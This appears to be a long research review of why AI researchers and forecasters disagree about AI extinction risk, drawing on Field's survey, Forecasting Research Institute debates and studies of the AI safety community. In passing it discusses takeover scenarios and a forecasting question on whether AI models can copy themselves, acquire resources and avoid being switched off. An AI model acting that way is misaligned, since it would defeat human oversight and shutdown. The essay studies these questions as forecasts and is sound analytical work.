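Field doesn't state how many safety researchers answered the nine statements, but the number can be inferred from their average responses. To two decimal places, all nine averages are multiples of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example, and 4.71 is 33/7), so the group almost certainly had seven members. By the same method, the averages for industry fit 14 people and those for academics fit 55. The published breakdown by occupation, in which 9.3% were safety researchers, fits a total of 86 people better than 111, so some respondents probably left before they reached the occupation question.

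Seven people out of about 80 can have a large effect on a correlation if their answers to both questions are unusual, because a correlation is the average of each person's distance from the mean on one question multiplied by their distance from the mean on the other, with both distances measured in standard deviations.

The seven safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether risks are overstated, compared with 3.13 for everyone, which puts them about 1.3 standard deviations below the mean. Field shows their familiarity only in a chart, so its distance from the mean has to be a guess. If they answered halfway between "Know a fair amount" and "Know it well", they would be about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, judging by the percentages for the whole sample. Each of them then contributes 1.7 × −1.3, or about −2.2, and the seven together contribute about −15. Dividing by 83 people (the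 three groups plus roughly seven others) gives a contribution to the correlation of about −0.19. The full correlation is about −0.20 if familiarity and opinion are completely unrelated among everyone else, because the seven also shift the averages from which the others are measured.

The seven could account for anywhere from half of the correlation Field found to all of it, depending on how well they knew the concept and how many people answered. If all seven knew it only "a fair amount" and all 111 people answered, they would produce a correlation of about −0.1. If all seven knew it "well" and 83 people answered, they would produce one of about −0.25, which is stronger than Field's.

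Such a correlation would be real, but we could infer very little from it about mainstream researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship, which paid for the study and to which Field also belonged. Their familiarity and concern may both come from their decision to join it. The correlation among the 55 academics alone would be informative, but the paper doesn't give it.

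One of Field's results is harder to attribute to the seven safety researchers. Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. None of the seven can have agreed, because their average answer was 1.29 and a single 4 would have made it at least 1.43. If 111 people answered, about 26 knew the concept, and four of them agreed. Even if all seven safety researchers were among the 26, removing them leaves four out of 19, or 21%, which is still about half the rate among the others.

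With 19 people, that difference could be due to chance. But it is the survey's best sign that knowledge may matter outside the safety community, and it makes sense, since someone who has studied how to supervise very capable systems has probably thought about how supervision fails. The result for instrumental convergence is weaker. Of those who knew that concept, 29% expected AIs to be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest, and chance could easily produce that gap in a sample of this size.

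### Four readings and no clear change of mind

Assigning readings at random was in principle a better test than the correlations. One group read an extract from Stuart Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, the 2014 text whose argument AI Impacts summarised in its surveys. Another read part of *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, which is mostly about the dangers of technologies other than AI. A third read a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. For comparison, the fourth group read a WIRED article on preventing the malicious use of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk.

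Respondents found Russell's extract the most convincing. After the readings, they were slightly less likely to call the risks overstated and slightly more likely to think researchers should be concerned, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. The texts by Aschenbrenner and WIRED got similar reactions, though they have little in common.

If people are unconcerned because nobody has told them the argument, telling them should make at least some difference. Field found no clear difference, which counts somewhat against the unfamiliarity explanation. Field suggests that people have settled worldviews and may become defensive when someone challenges them. They may also have had good reasons not to change their minds. Some readers understood what they had read and found it unpersuasive. One complained that there was "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".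 Another objected to extrapolating from a graph, since by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the shortest length that has any meaning in physics.

However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. By a rough calculation, a study of this size could reliably detect a text's effect only if it shifted the average answer by more than half a point, even if people gave nearly the same answers when asked twice. Russell's extract could therefore have closed a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether risks are overstated without Field detecting it.

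The other 24 people left the survey before the final part. If some of them left because a dramatic text annoyed them, the remaining readers of that text would be more sympathetic than the people who read the WIRED article, and the comparison would be unfair.

Reading an extract for a few minutes is also very different from knowing a literature. Proponents of the unfamiliarity explanation might expect people to change their minds only after raising their objections and hearing the replies. Gates's interviews were closer to that, and about half of the interviewees later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, though they didn't say in which direction. Field didn't test whether the readers had understood the argument or ask them again weeks later. The result is evidence that a short text won't change many researchers' minds, but we can't infer from it what a course or a long argument would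 do.

### Evidence from 2026

Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that put Field's familiarity questions to a new sample of researchers. The closest was *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, gave a short talk. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him, and the audience asked questions. The event lasted about an hour, and 89 people answered the survey both before and after it.

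Before the talk, people who had heard a lot about the arguments gave much the same probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment as those who had heard little. The talk raised estimates most among those who had heard little. Of the 15 people who had heard "a little", nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the group's average rose by 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard "a great deal", the average rose by three points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

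The unfamiliarity explanation predicts the increase in worry among newcomers. But if learning the arguments made people permanently more worried, those who already knew them should have been more worried at the start, and they weren't. The effect may wear off, or people who read more may also find better objections. Kestin and Soares suggest something like the second possibility for the experts, who may have been better able to appreciate points such as the advantage of training AI on human writing.

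This is weak evidence about AI researchers. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers in any subject. The median estimate before the talk was already around 50%, compared with 5% among the machine-learning authors in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, so well-informed people who dismiss the risk mostly did not attend. Their absence could hide a connection between knowledge and concern, in either direction. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and people may give a higher estimate simply because they have just spent an hour with someone who holds a high one.

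Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of the 182 people they invited to discuss automated AI research, and the answers suggest where researchers come across such ideas. Every interviewee then working at a leading AI company said colleagues there regularly discussed AI that improves itself. Academics had often given it little thought, and one doctoral student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Another said anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

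One company researcher said these conversations included colleagues who don't believe in AGI. These colleagues would be ideal subjects for a better version of Field's survey, because they hear the arguments at work whether or not they find them convincing. Comparing companies with universities would be less useful. Several participants said "deep believers" often leave academia for the companies, which would make company researchers more convinced on average even if nobody changed their mind after arriving.

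## Forecasters and experts who debated AI risk at length

Field's respondents spent a few minutes on a safety text and hardly changed their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies how well people predict events, ran two projects in which forecasters and experts discussed AI risk for months. In both, the participants still disagreed greatly at the end.

### The tournament of 2022

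The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments, mostly on political questions that resolve within two years. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and similar subjects. They ranged from well-published AI researchers to generalists who study existential risk at think tanks.

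The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so anyone who knew a good argument had an incentive to share it. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe, which the institute defines as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

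These are the final medians. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, so the opening gap must have been similar. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their opinions when a forecast can't be checked for decades. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

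The second finding suggests a bias. But we would also expect the first from people who sincerely accept the safety argument, because that argument is about what happens once AI surpasses people and implies little about next year's test scores.

Critics blamed the tournament. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments about extinction, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, who took part, did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong that he was unprepared to explain to sceptics why AI was more than hype.

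### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute answered these criticisms with a smaller and more intense project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) calls the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

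The team chose eleven sceptics from the tournament who had put extinction from AI below 1% and had given good reasons for their forecasts. Nine were superforecasters and two experts. The eleven members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists with knowledge of AI, whom the team expected to give a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first of them.

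The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century may be decisive, and most of them attended three question-and-answer sessions with people who work on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, during which each had to summarise the other's view. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

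Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This was defined narrowly as human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years to fewer than a million people or to an economy of less than $1 trillion a year. A future in which AI takes control but leaves billions of people alive would not meet this definition, though it would count as "disempowerment" in the AI Impacts surveys.

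The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one mentioned something that could have come from the debate, a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

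The disagreement was also large on a question that didn't depend on whether a few people would survive in remote places. The median forecasts for AI killing over 60% of humanity within five years were 32% and 1%.

Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well. When asked for the sceptics' best arguments, the concerned group gave mostly the same ones as the sceptics did: many things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the case for danger is mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, the sceptics named instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion that misunderstanding isn't the cause of the disagreement. "Moderate" seems right, because someone can list an argument without grasping why others find it convincing, and some participants complained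 that the other side had misunderstood them.

### How much a single question could settle

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk. The team collected about 250 ideas and asked for quick forecasts on the best 33, almost all of which will have an answer by 2030. The strongest crux for bringing the groups together was whether, by 2030, an organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, will conclude that the best models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

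The team measured a crux by comparing every sceptic with every concerned participant, for a total of 121 pairs. The middle pair on this question was a sceptic and a concerned participant, given the aliases Blake and Yael respectively.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
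| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The team then combined Blake's and Yael's estimates of how likely the finding is. They converted each estimate into odds (0.176 for Blake and 0.460 for Yael), multiplied the two and took the square root. The result, 0.285, corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The gap after 2030 would be 30.3 points with the finding and 19.2 without it, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points. Learning the answer would therefore be expected to narrow the 22.7-point gap by only about one point.

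The best crux Rosenberg and colleagues found reduces the disagreement by 5.35% on their official measure, which is logarithmic and gives more weight to a change from 0.1% to 0.2% than to one from 15% to 18%. When disagreement is measured in percentage points, the reduction is between 4% and 5%.

Even that small convergence depends on averaging the two forecasts. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a person who expects the evidence to lower her estimate on average should already have lowered it. With Blake's 15%, the gap would shrink to 20.9 points.

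A crux works well when two people agree on what an event would imply but disagree about whether it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%, so learning in 2030 whether it happened would remove nearly all their disagreement. Blake and Yael's case is different because Blake would barely react even if the testers found the dangerous abilities.

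Blake was unusually unmoved. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if such abilities were found by 2030, but thought there was only a 1% chance of that. Most of the expected convergence therefore comes from the case where nobody finds them by then, which would lower the median concerned participant's estimate from 25% to about 23%.

Some popular topics had no value as cruxes. The median person in each group would not change her estimate if American growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. Other questions would be expected to push the groups further apart. For example, if at least three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant would drop to 6% and the median sceptic would not move, but because both groups consider this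 unlikely, the expected result is a slightly wider gap.

All of these figures depend on people knowing how they would react to hypothetical events, and there is good reason to doubt that they do. The team asked twice about a pair of disasters in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people by 2030. After ten minutes' thought, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe if these disasters occurred was 37%. After about an hour, it was 17%, lower than their estimate without any disasters. The concerned participants also said that new policies would have little effect on their estimates, yet three of them lowered theirs during the project because of the political response to GPT-4.

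### Agreement over a thousand years

Both groups expected powerful AI, defined as AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. Disagreement about whether capable AI is possible therefore can't explain the 20-point gap between these participants. It might explain such a gap among the NeurIPS and ICML authors who told Gates that AGI would never come.

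The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median estimate was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics argued that many tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide not to use the AI it had built. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

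At one participant's suggestion, the team asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their lives to below 4 out of 10.

| When AI first causes one of these outcomes | Concerned group (median) | Sceptics (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
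| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude from the last row that the groups give similar totals, 40% and 30%. (The sceptics' column adds up to more than 100% because each figure is a separate median.) 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlights this result and says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years.

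The two groups agree less than it appears, because they were mostly worried about different outcomes. The median sceptic gave a 4% chance that people would misuse AI in ways that make life much worse before 2100, and a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by then. The concerned group's figures were 2% and 12%. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead.

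Still, the result shows that "sceptic" is a misleading label for some of these people, one of whom wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." People whose probability estimates differ by a factor of 20 could support the same safety policies, and agreeing on the probability would not prevent a disagreement about whether to act now or in 2150.

### Starting assumptions that no forecast would test

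The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group pointed out that many large mammals died out on most continents after a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something much smarter.

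This choice affects the estimated risk. Suppose an outcome depends on four conditions, each with an even chance once the earlier ones hold, so that the chance of all four holding is about 6%. A sceptic who lists four things that must go wrong for humanity to die out gets a 6% risk of extinction, while a concerned participant who lists four things that must go right for humanity to survive gets a 94% risk. One concerned participant drew nearly the same distinction, calling the two styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". Carlsmith's six premises follow the default-success style, which may be one reason his original estimate was as low as 5%.

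The groups also trusted different kinds of evidence. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics wanted to see the danger demonstrated. Among the cruxes that will resolve by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Sceptics would learn a lot if superforecasters became worried, presumably because something must have convinced them. They would learn nothing if worried researchers became calmer, because they don't trust the reasoning that made those researchers worried.

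That lack of trust helps explain why the debate had so little effect. If Blake considered Yael as good a judge as himself, her 22.9% would be a reason to raise his 0.2% even before he heard her arguments. Rosenberg and colleagues don't know where such differences come from, but they mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible causes. They also note that the sceptics met more deadlines and so seemed more conscientious.

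### How the forecasts have fared

By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had been resolved, and the institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had done so by more. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome that experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%.

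This counts against the superforecasters' judgement of AI, though less than it may seem. Across all the resolved questions, which also covered energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple forecast of no change. The most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about existential risk than the others. Accuracy over three years therefore doesn't yet show whose predictions about 2100 to believe.

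The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of monthly surveys described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Participants don't debate, but LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this may help separate real changes of mind from noise, which the AI Impacts series cannot do because its respondents differ each time. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists. The others were economists, people in industry and staff of policy think tanks.

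*Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts in the first three survey waves, and that where they differed, the experts tended to expect more progress. It found no systematic differences between computer scientists and the other professions. This is some evidence that technical knowledge of AI does not lead people to a distinctive view of its future, though the questions in these waves were mostly about what AI will be able to do and how people will use it.

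In the spring of 2026, the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved in nine months. Most likely, both groups raised their estimates because they had watched AI improve, and the superforecasters raised theirs more because they had expected less of it.

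The superforecasters now expect slightly earlier dates than the experts on some questions. The median member of each group thinks AGI is 80% likely to arrive this century. If it does, the superforecasters expect it in 2047 and the experts in 2050. The panel defines AGI as an AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. Strictly speaking, panellists forecast when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. After readers objected in 2025 that the institute had presented answers to another question of this kind as the respondents' own probabilities, it corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

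AI has continued to progress faster than forecast. When the spring survey opened on 20 April, the best AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert an hour and a half. Experts expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

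In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress is rapid until 2030, and 2% if it is slow. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament had given 12% without any such condition. The newer experts seem somewhat less worried, even though AI progressed faster than expected in those four years. But they come from different professions, and the 2022 experts included people who study existential risk for a living, so the change may only reflect whom the institute asked.

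Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about smaller disasters. They gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, while the experts gave 62%. These estimates are close, but the two groups may still disagree about extinction, as they did in 2022, when they also often agreed about the near future.

### Did the choice of participants produce the stalemate?

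The institute selected the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration because they disagreed, which makes the collaboration's main result hard to generalise. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament and still put the chance of extinction below 1%, so anyone the arguments could easily persuade was less likely to be in the group.

Suppose 100 researchers begin unworried, and a full hearing of the arguments would persuade 60 of them. If the tournament gave them that hearing, a team that afterwards looked for people who put the risk below 1% would find mainly the other 40. The team would then see almost no change in their estimates over eight weeks, although the arguments had persuaded most of the researchers who heard them. The concerned group had a similar bias, since the team wanted people who could present the case for concern clearly, and such people have usually been committed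 to it for years.

The tournament is better evidence on this point, because the institute didn't choose its 169 participants for their disagreement about AI, and they didn't converge either. If a full hearing persuaded 60 in 100 people, the superforecasters' median forecast should have risen a lot. But Alexander questioned whether the tournament gave them a full hearing, and that doubt remains. The tournament recruited fairly broadly but had shallow discussion, while the other project had deep discussion among people picked from the extremes.

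Projects of this kind often end in stalemate, but not always. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports on scholars who had worked with their opponents on other disputes. About 34% of them said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, whereas Blake and Yael had to wait until 2030 for their best test.

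Several sceptics in the two projects spent 80 hours or more on the subject, summarised the safety arguments accurately and kept their estimates below 1%, so understanding the arguments does not always make people worried. The projects also refute the claim that experts are worried only because they have never met a thoughtful critic. Neither result shows how many mainstream researchers would change their minds. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, whose objections came from the general difficulty of prediction. A computer vision researcher might instead doubt the conclusion because of what she knows about training neural networks, and different evidence might persuade her.

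## Studies of the AI safety community and its distance from other research

Most of the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates already worked on AI risk, and the debates changed their views only a little. Several studies of the AI safety community examine how people enter it, whom they work with and whose criticism they hear. These studies bear on whether safety researchers worry more because they have learned something others haven't, or because worried people are more likely to join.

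### Forums, grants and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a sociological study of the AI safety field in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* treats effective altruists, people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers as one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and methods of producing knowledge. The team examined four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

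They argue that recruiting and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this community, because newcomers get ideas, career advice and new research from the same forums. Grants sped this up in 2022, when the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, paid for many of the community's projects. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's company FTX went bankrupt, but by then members had spread through companies, universities and policy organisations.

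Ahmed and colleagues deliberately leave out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so their study can't show that AI safety is unusual. Particle physicists, for example, also train their own successors, share funders and mostly read one another's work. The study describes four activities, but it doesn't show how much the community changes its members' beliefs or whether those beliefs are true.

The field differs more clearly from most of academia in how it reviews work. Many alignment researchers publish first, or only, on LessWrong. According to Transformer, the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. A job in alignment isn't enough to qualify, so an outsider who wants to join must first impress people who already argue the way the community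 does.

Peer review in computer science also has problems. It is unpaid and slow, and enough reviewers now have ChatGPT do their reviews that ICML has publicly condemned the practice. Machine-learning researchers of every kind post their papers online before review. Transformer also credits the forums with quick, detailed discussion that is rare in traditional venues.

### Who writes papers with whom

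Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics, the study of present harms such as biased algorithms. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, they collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. They then built a network of 4,564 authors by linking people who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection.

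The study's main finding is that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors who work exclusively on one subject, which can't be right. If the authors were that exclusive, there would be no links between the fields, because a paper by two authors from different fields would have to contain only safety terms and also only ethics terms. Moreover, 51% of the authors in the network had used terms from both lists, yet the published percentages account for all the links without a mixed group. For every link between the fields, the 73.5% implies about 2.8 links within safety and the 68.2% implies about 2.1 within ethics. That makes 4.9 links out of 5.9, or 83.1%.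 Most likely, the calculation assigned the mixed authors to whichever field they leaned towards.

This way of labelling people makes co-authors look more alike than they are, because a shared paper counts towards both of their labels. Suppose everyone in a field has written two papers, each randomly on safety or ethics, and chooses co-authors regardless of subject. If a coin toss decides the label when a person's two papers differ, each co-author has a 75% chance of getting the shared paper's label, and two co-authors have the same label 62.5% of the time instead of 50%. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels were randomly shuffled, but shuffling removes this effect and so can't correct for it. Since 83.1% is well above 62.5%, the separation is probably real but smaller than it looks.

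They also found that a few people provide most of the links between the fields. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, were on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two fields, and the top 5% were on 88%. (The abstract says 5% of "papers", but the results count authors.) With shuffled labels, these shares were still 53% and 86%. The same people would link the halves of this network however it was divided, in almost every case, so the finding mostly shows that the network has hubs. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduced the share of the top 1% to zero, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign of fragility, but it also fell to zero in both kinds of randomised network.

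The distances between authors don't suggest that safety and ethics researchers form closed groups either. Among pairs of safety researchers, 23.6% were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 16.9% of mixed pairs and 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. An ethics researcher was therefore slightly more likely to be within five links of a random safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Safety researchers seem to be more closely connected to one another than ethics researchers are.

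The study is less informative about the distance between safety and ordinary machine learning. Its safety terms include "explainability", "validation" and "out-of-distribution", so many of the people it counts as safety researchers may never have thought about extinction. It also misses people who publish on the forums, who are probably the most isolated, because it covers only conference papers.

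*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, maps collaborations within AI safety. It finds that individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities with companies. This suggests that some safety researchers work closely with people outside their own institutions, but the sample was hand-picked, so it can't show how common this is.

### Safety research that never mentions extinction

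In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) examined what published safety research is about. In November 2023 they searched two databases for AI papers that mentioned safety, robustness or alignment, and found 2,666. They added 117 by following citations from eleven influential papers, then read through the results and kept 383.

They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training photographs that cause an image classifier to fail. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an agent would let people correct it and the few papers directly about existential risk. Kasirzadeh (2025) adds in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* that about two thirds of the papers proposed or tested a concrete fix.

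A researcher can therefore spend a career on AI safety, in this sense, without encountering Carlsmith's six premises. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that equating AI safety with preventing extinction drives such researchers away and leads people who doubt the extinction argument to resist safety measures in general.

The review can't show how much extinction matters to people who call themselves safety researchers. The search term "robust" brings in a large literature on noisy data, whose authors might not consider themselves part of the field. The review also leaves out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most preprints, as its authors acknowledge. Even if half of all safety researchers thought only about extinction, the search could easily miss them. Some papers relevant to the core argument are also in other categories. For instance, work on agents whose goals differ from human preferences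 comes under "lack of control enforcement".

Kasirzadeh answers the objection that fixes for today's systems won't work on a superintelligence by pointing out that aviation safety began with simple inspections and became strict through decades of learning from failures. Her argument, like the hope that companies will solve alignment in the normal course of development, depends largely on whether smaller failures come before a fatal one. So the two groups of safety researchers may stay apart because they disagree about how AI will fail, not just because they read different papers.

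### How worried safety leaders are

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

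The corresponding median among machine-learning authors in the AI Impacts surveys was 5%. The summit's question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics, but these other disasters are unlikely to account for most of the fivefold gap. Some respondents also gave most of their probability to disempowerment, and one put extinction itself below 10%, but AI Impacts asked about disempowerment too.

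Even these respondents did not simply favor more resources for the dangers they considered greatest. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), they averaged −0.14 on whether the community should put more resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. By contrast, 43 of the 59 wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The question was about changes from current levels, so a respondent could consider misaligned AI the greatest danger and still think it already gets enough.

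Respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033, with AGI defined as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25. Within this group, expected timing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in views about risk.

One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a certain outlook, and guessed that the guests represented about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. The critic also noted that popular memos circulated before the event had promoted work on human takeovers. An organiser accepted both effects but thought the memos had mattered less, because many people had probably answered before reading them.

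### What selection alone could produce

A gap between 5% and 25% could arise without anyone learning anything, if people who are more worried about the risk are more likely to go into AI safety. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 students who start out in machine learning and never change their minds about the risk, 0.5% of those who put it at 5% might go into AI safety, compared with 1% of those who put it at 10% and 10% of those who put it at 25%.

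| Probability of catastrophe | Students | Go into AI safety | Stay in other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,000 | 30 | 5,970 |
| 10% | 3,000 | 30 | 2,970 |
| 25% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 160 | 9,840 |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 5% |

The safety researchers end up with a median of 25% and everyone else with 5%, as in the real surveys. Learning could produce the same medians if all 10,000 researchers had started at 5% and the 160 had moved to 25% after studying the arguments. A single round of surveys would not show which explanation is correct.

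Selection explains much less about the views of mainstream researchers. At the start, 40% of the students put the risk at 10% or more, and after the 160 have left for safety research, 39% of the rest still do. The share barely changes because the safety field is so small. Even among the 1,000 most worried students, 900 never join it. If mainstream researchers are less worried because of selection, the reason must be that worried people avoid machine learning altogether, not that they move into safety.

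To separate selection from learning, researchers would have to ask people for their estimates before they join and again years later. They could do this with applicants to training programmes such as MATS, a mentoring programme that now turns away most of its applicants, by comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed. The two groups should start out about equally worried, so if those who got in were clearly more worried than those who missed three years later, something about joining would have changed them.

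That something needn't be the arguments, since new friends, a new employer and a reputation for caring about AI risk could all have the same effect. Teaching the arguments to randomly chosen students, without offering them jobs or a community, would help isolate the arguments' effect. Such a study would also need to track people who become less worried and leave. Otherwise the average level of concern among those who remain would rise even if nobody had become more concerned, and the rise could be mistaken for learning.

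People can also learn before they join. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical recruit who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* first and chooses a career afterwards. If the book persuaded her, she would already be worried when surveyed on her first day at work. That result would suggest selection, even though an argument had changed her mind. People should therefore first be surveyed before they have read much about the subject, perhaps in their first year at university.

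### Do safety researchers read outside work?

Mainstream and safety researchers may each know little of the other's literature. According to the publication Transformer, researchers who study language models have complained that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a neural network, "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream venues and so tend to reinvent existing methods.

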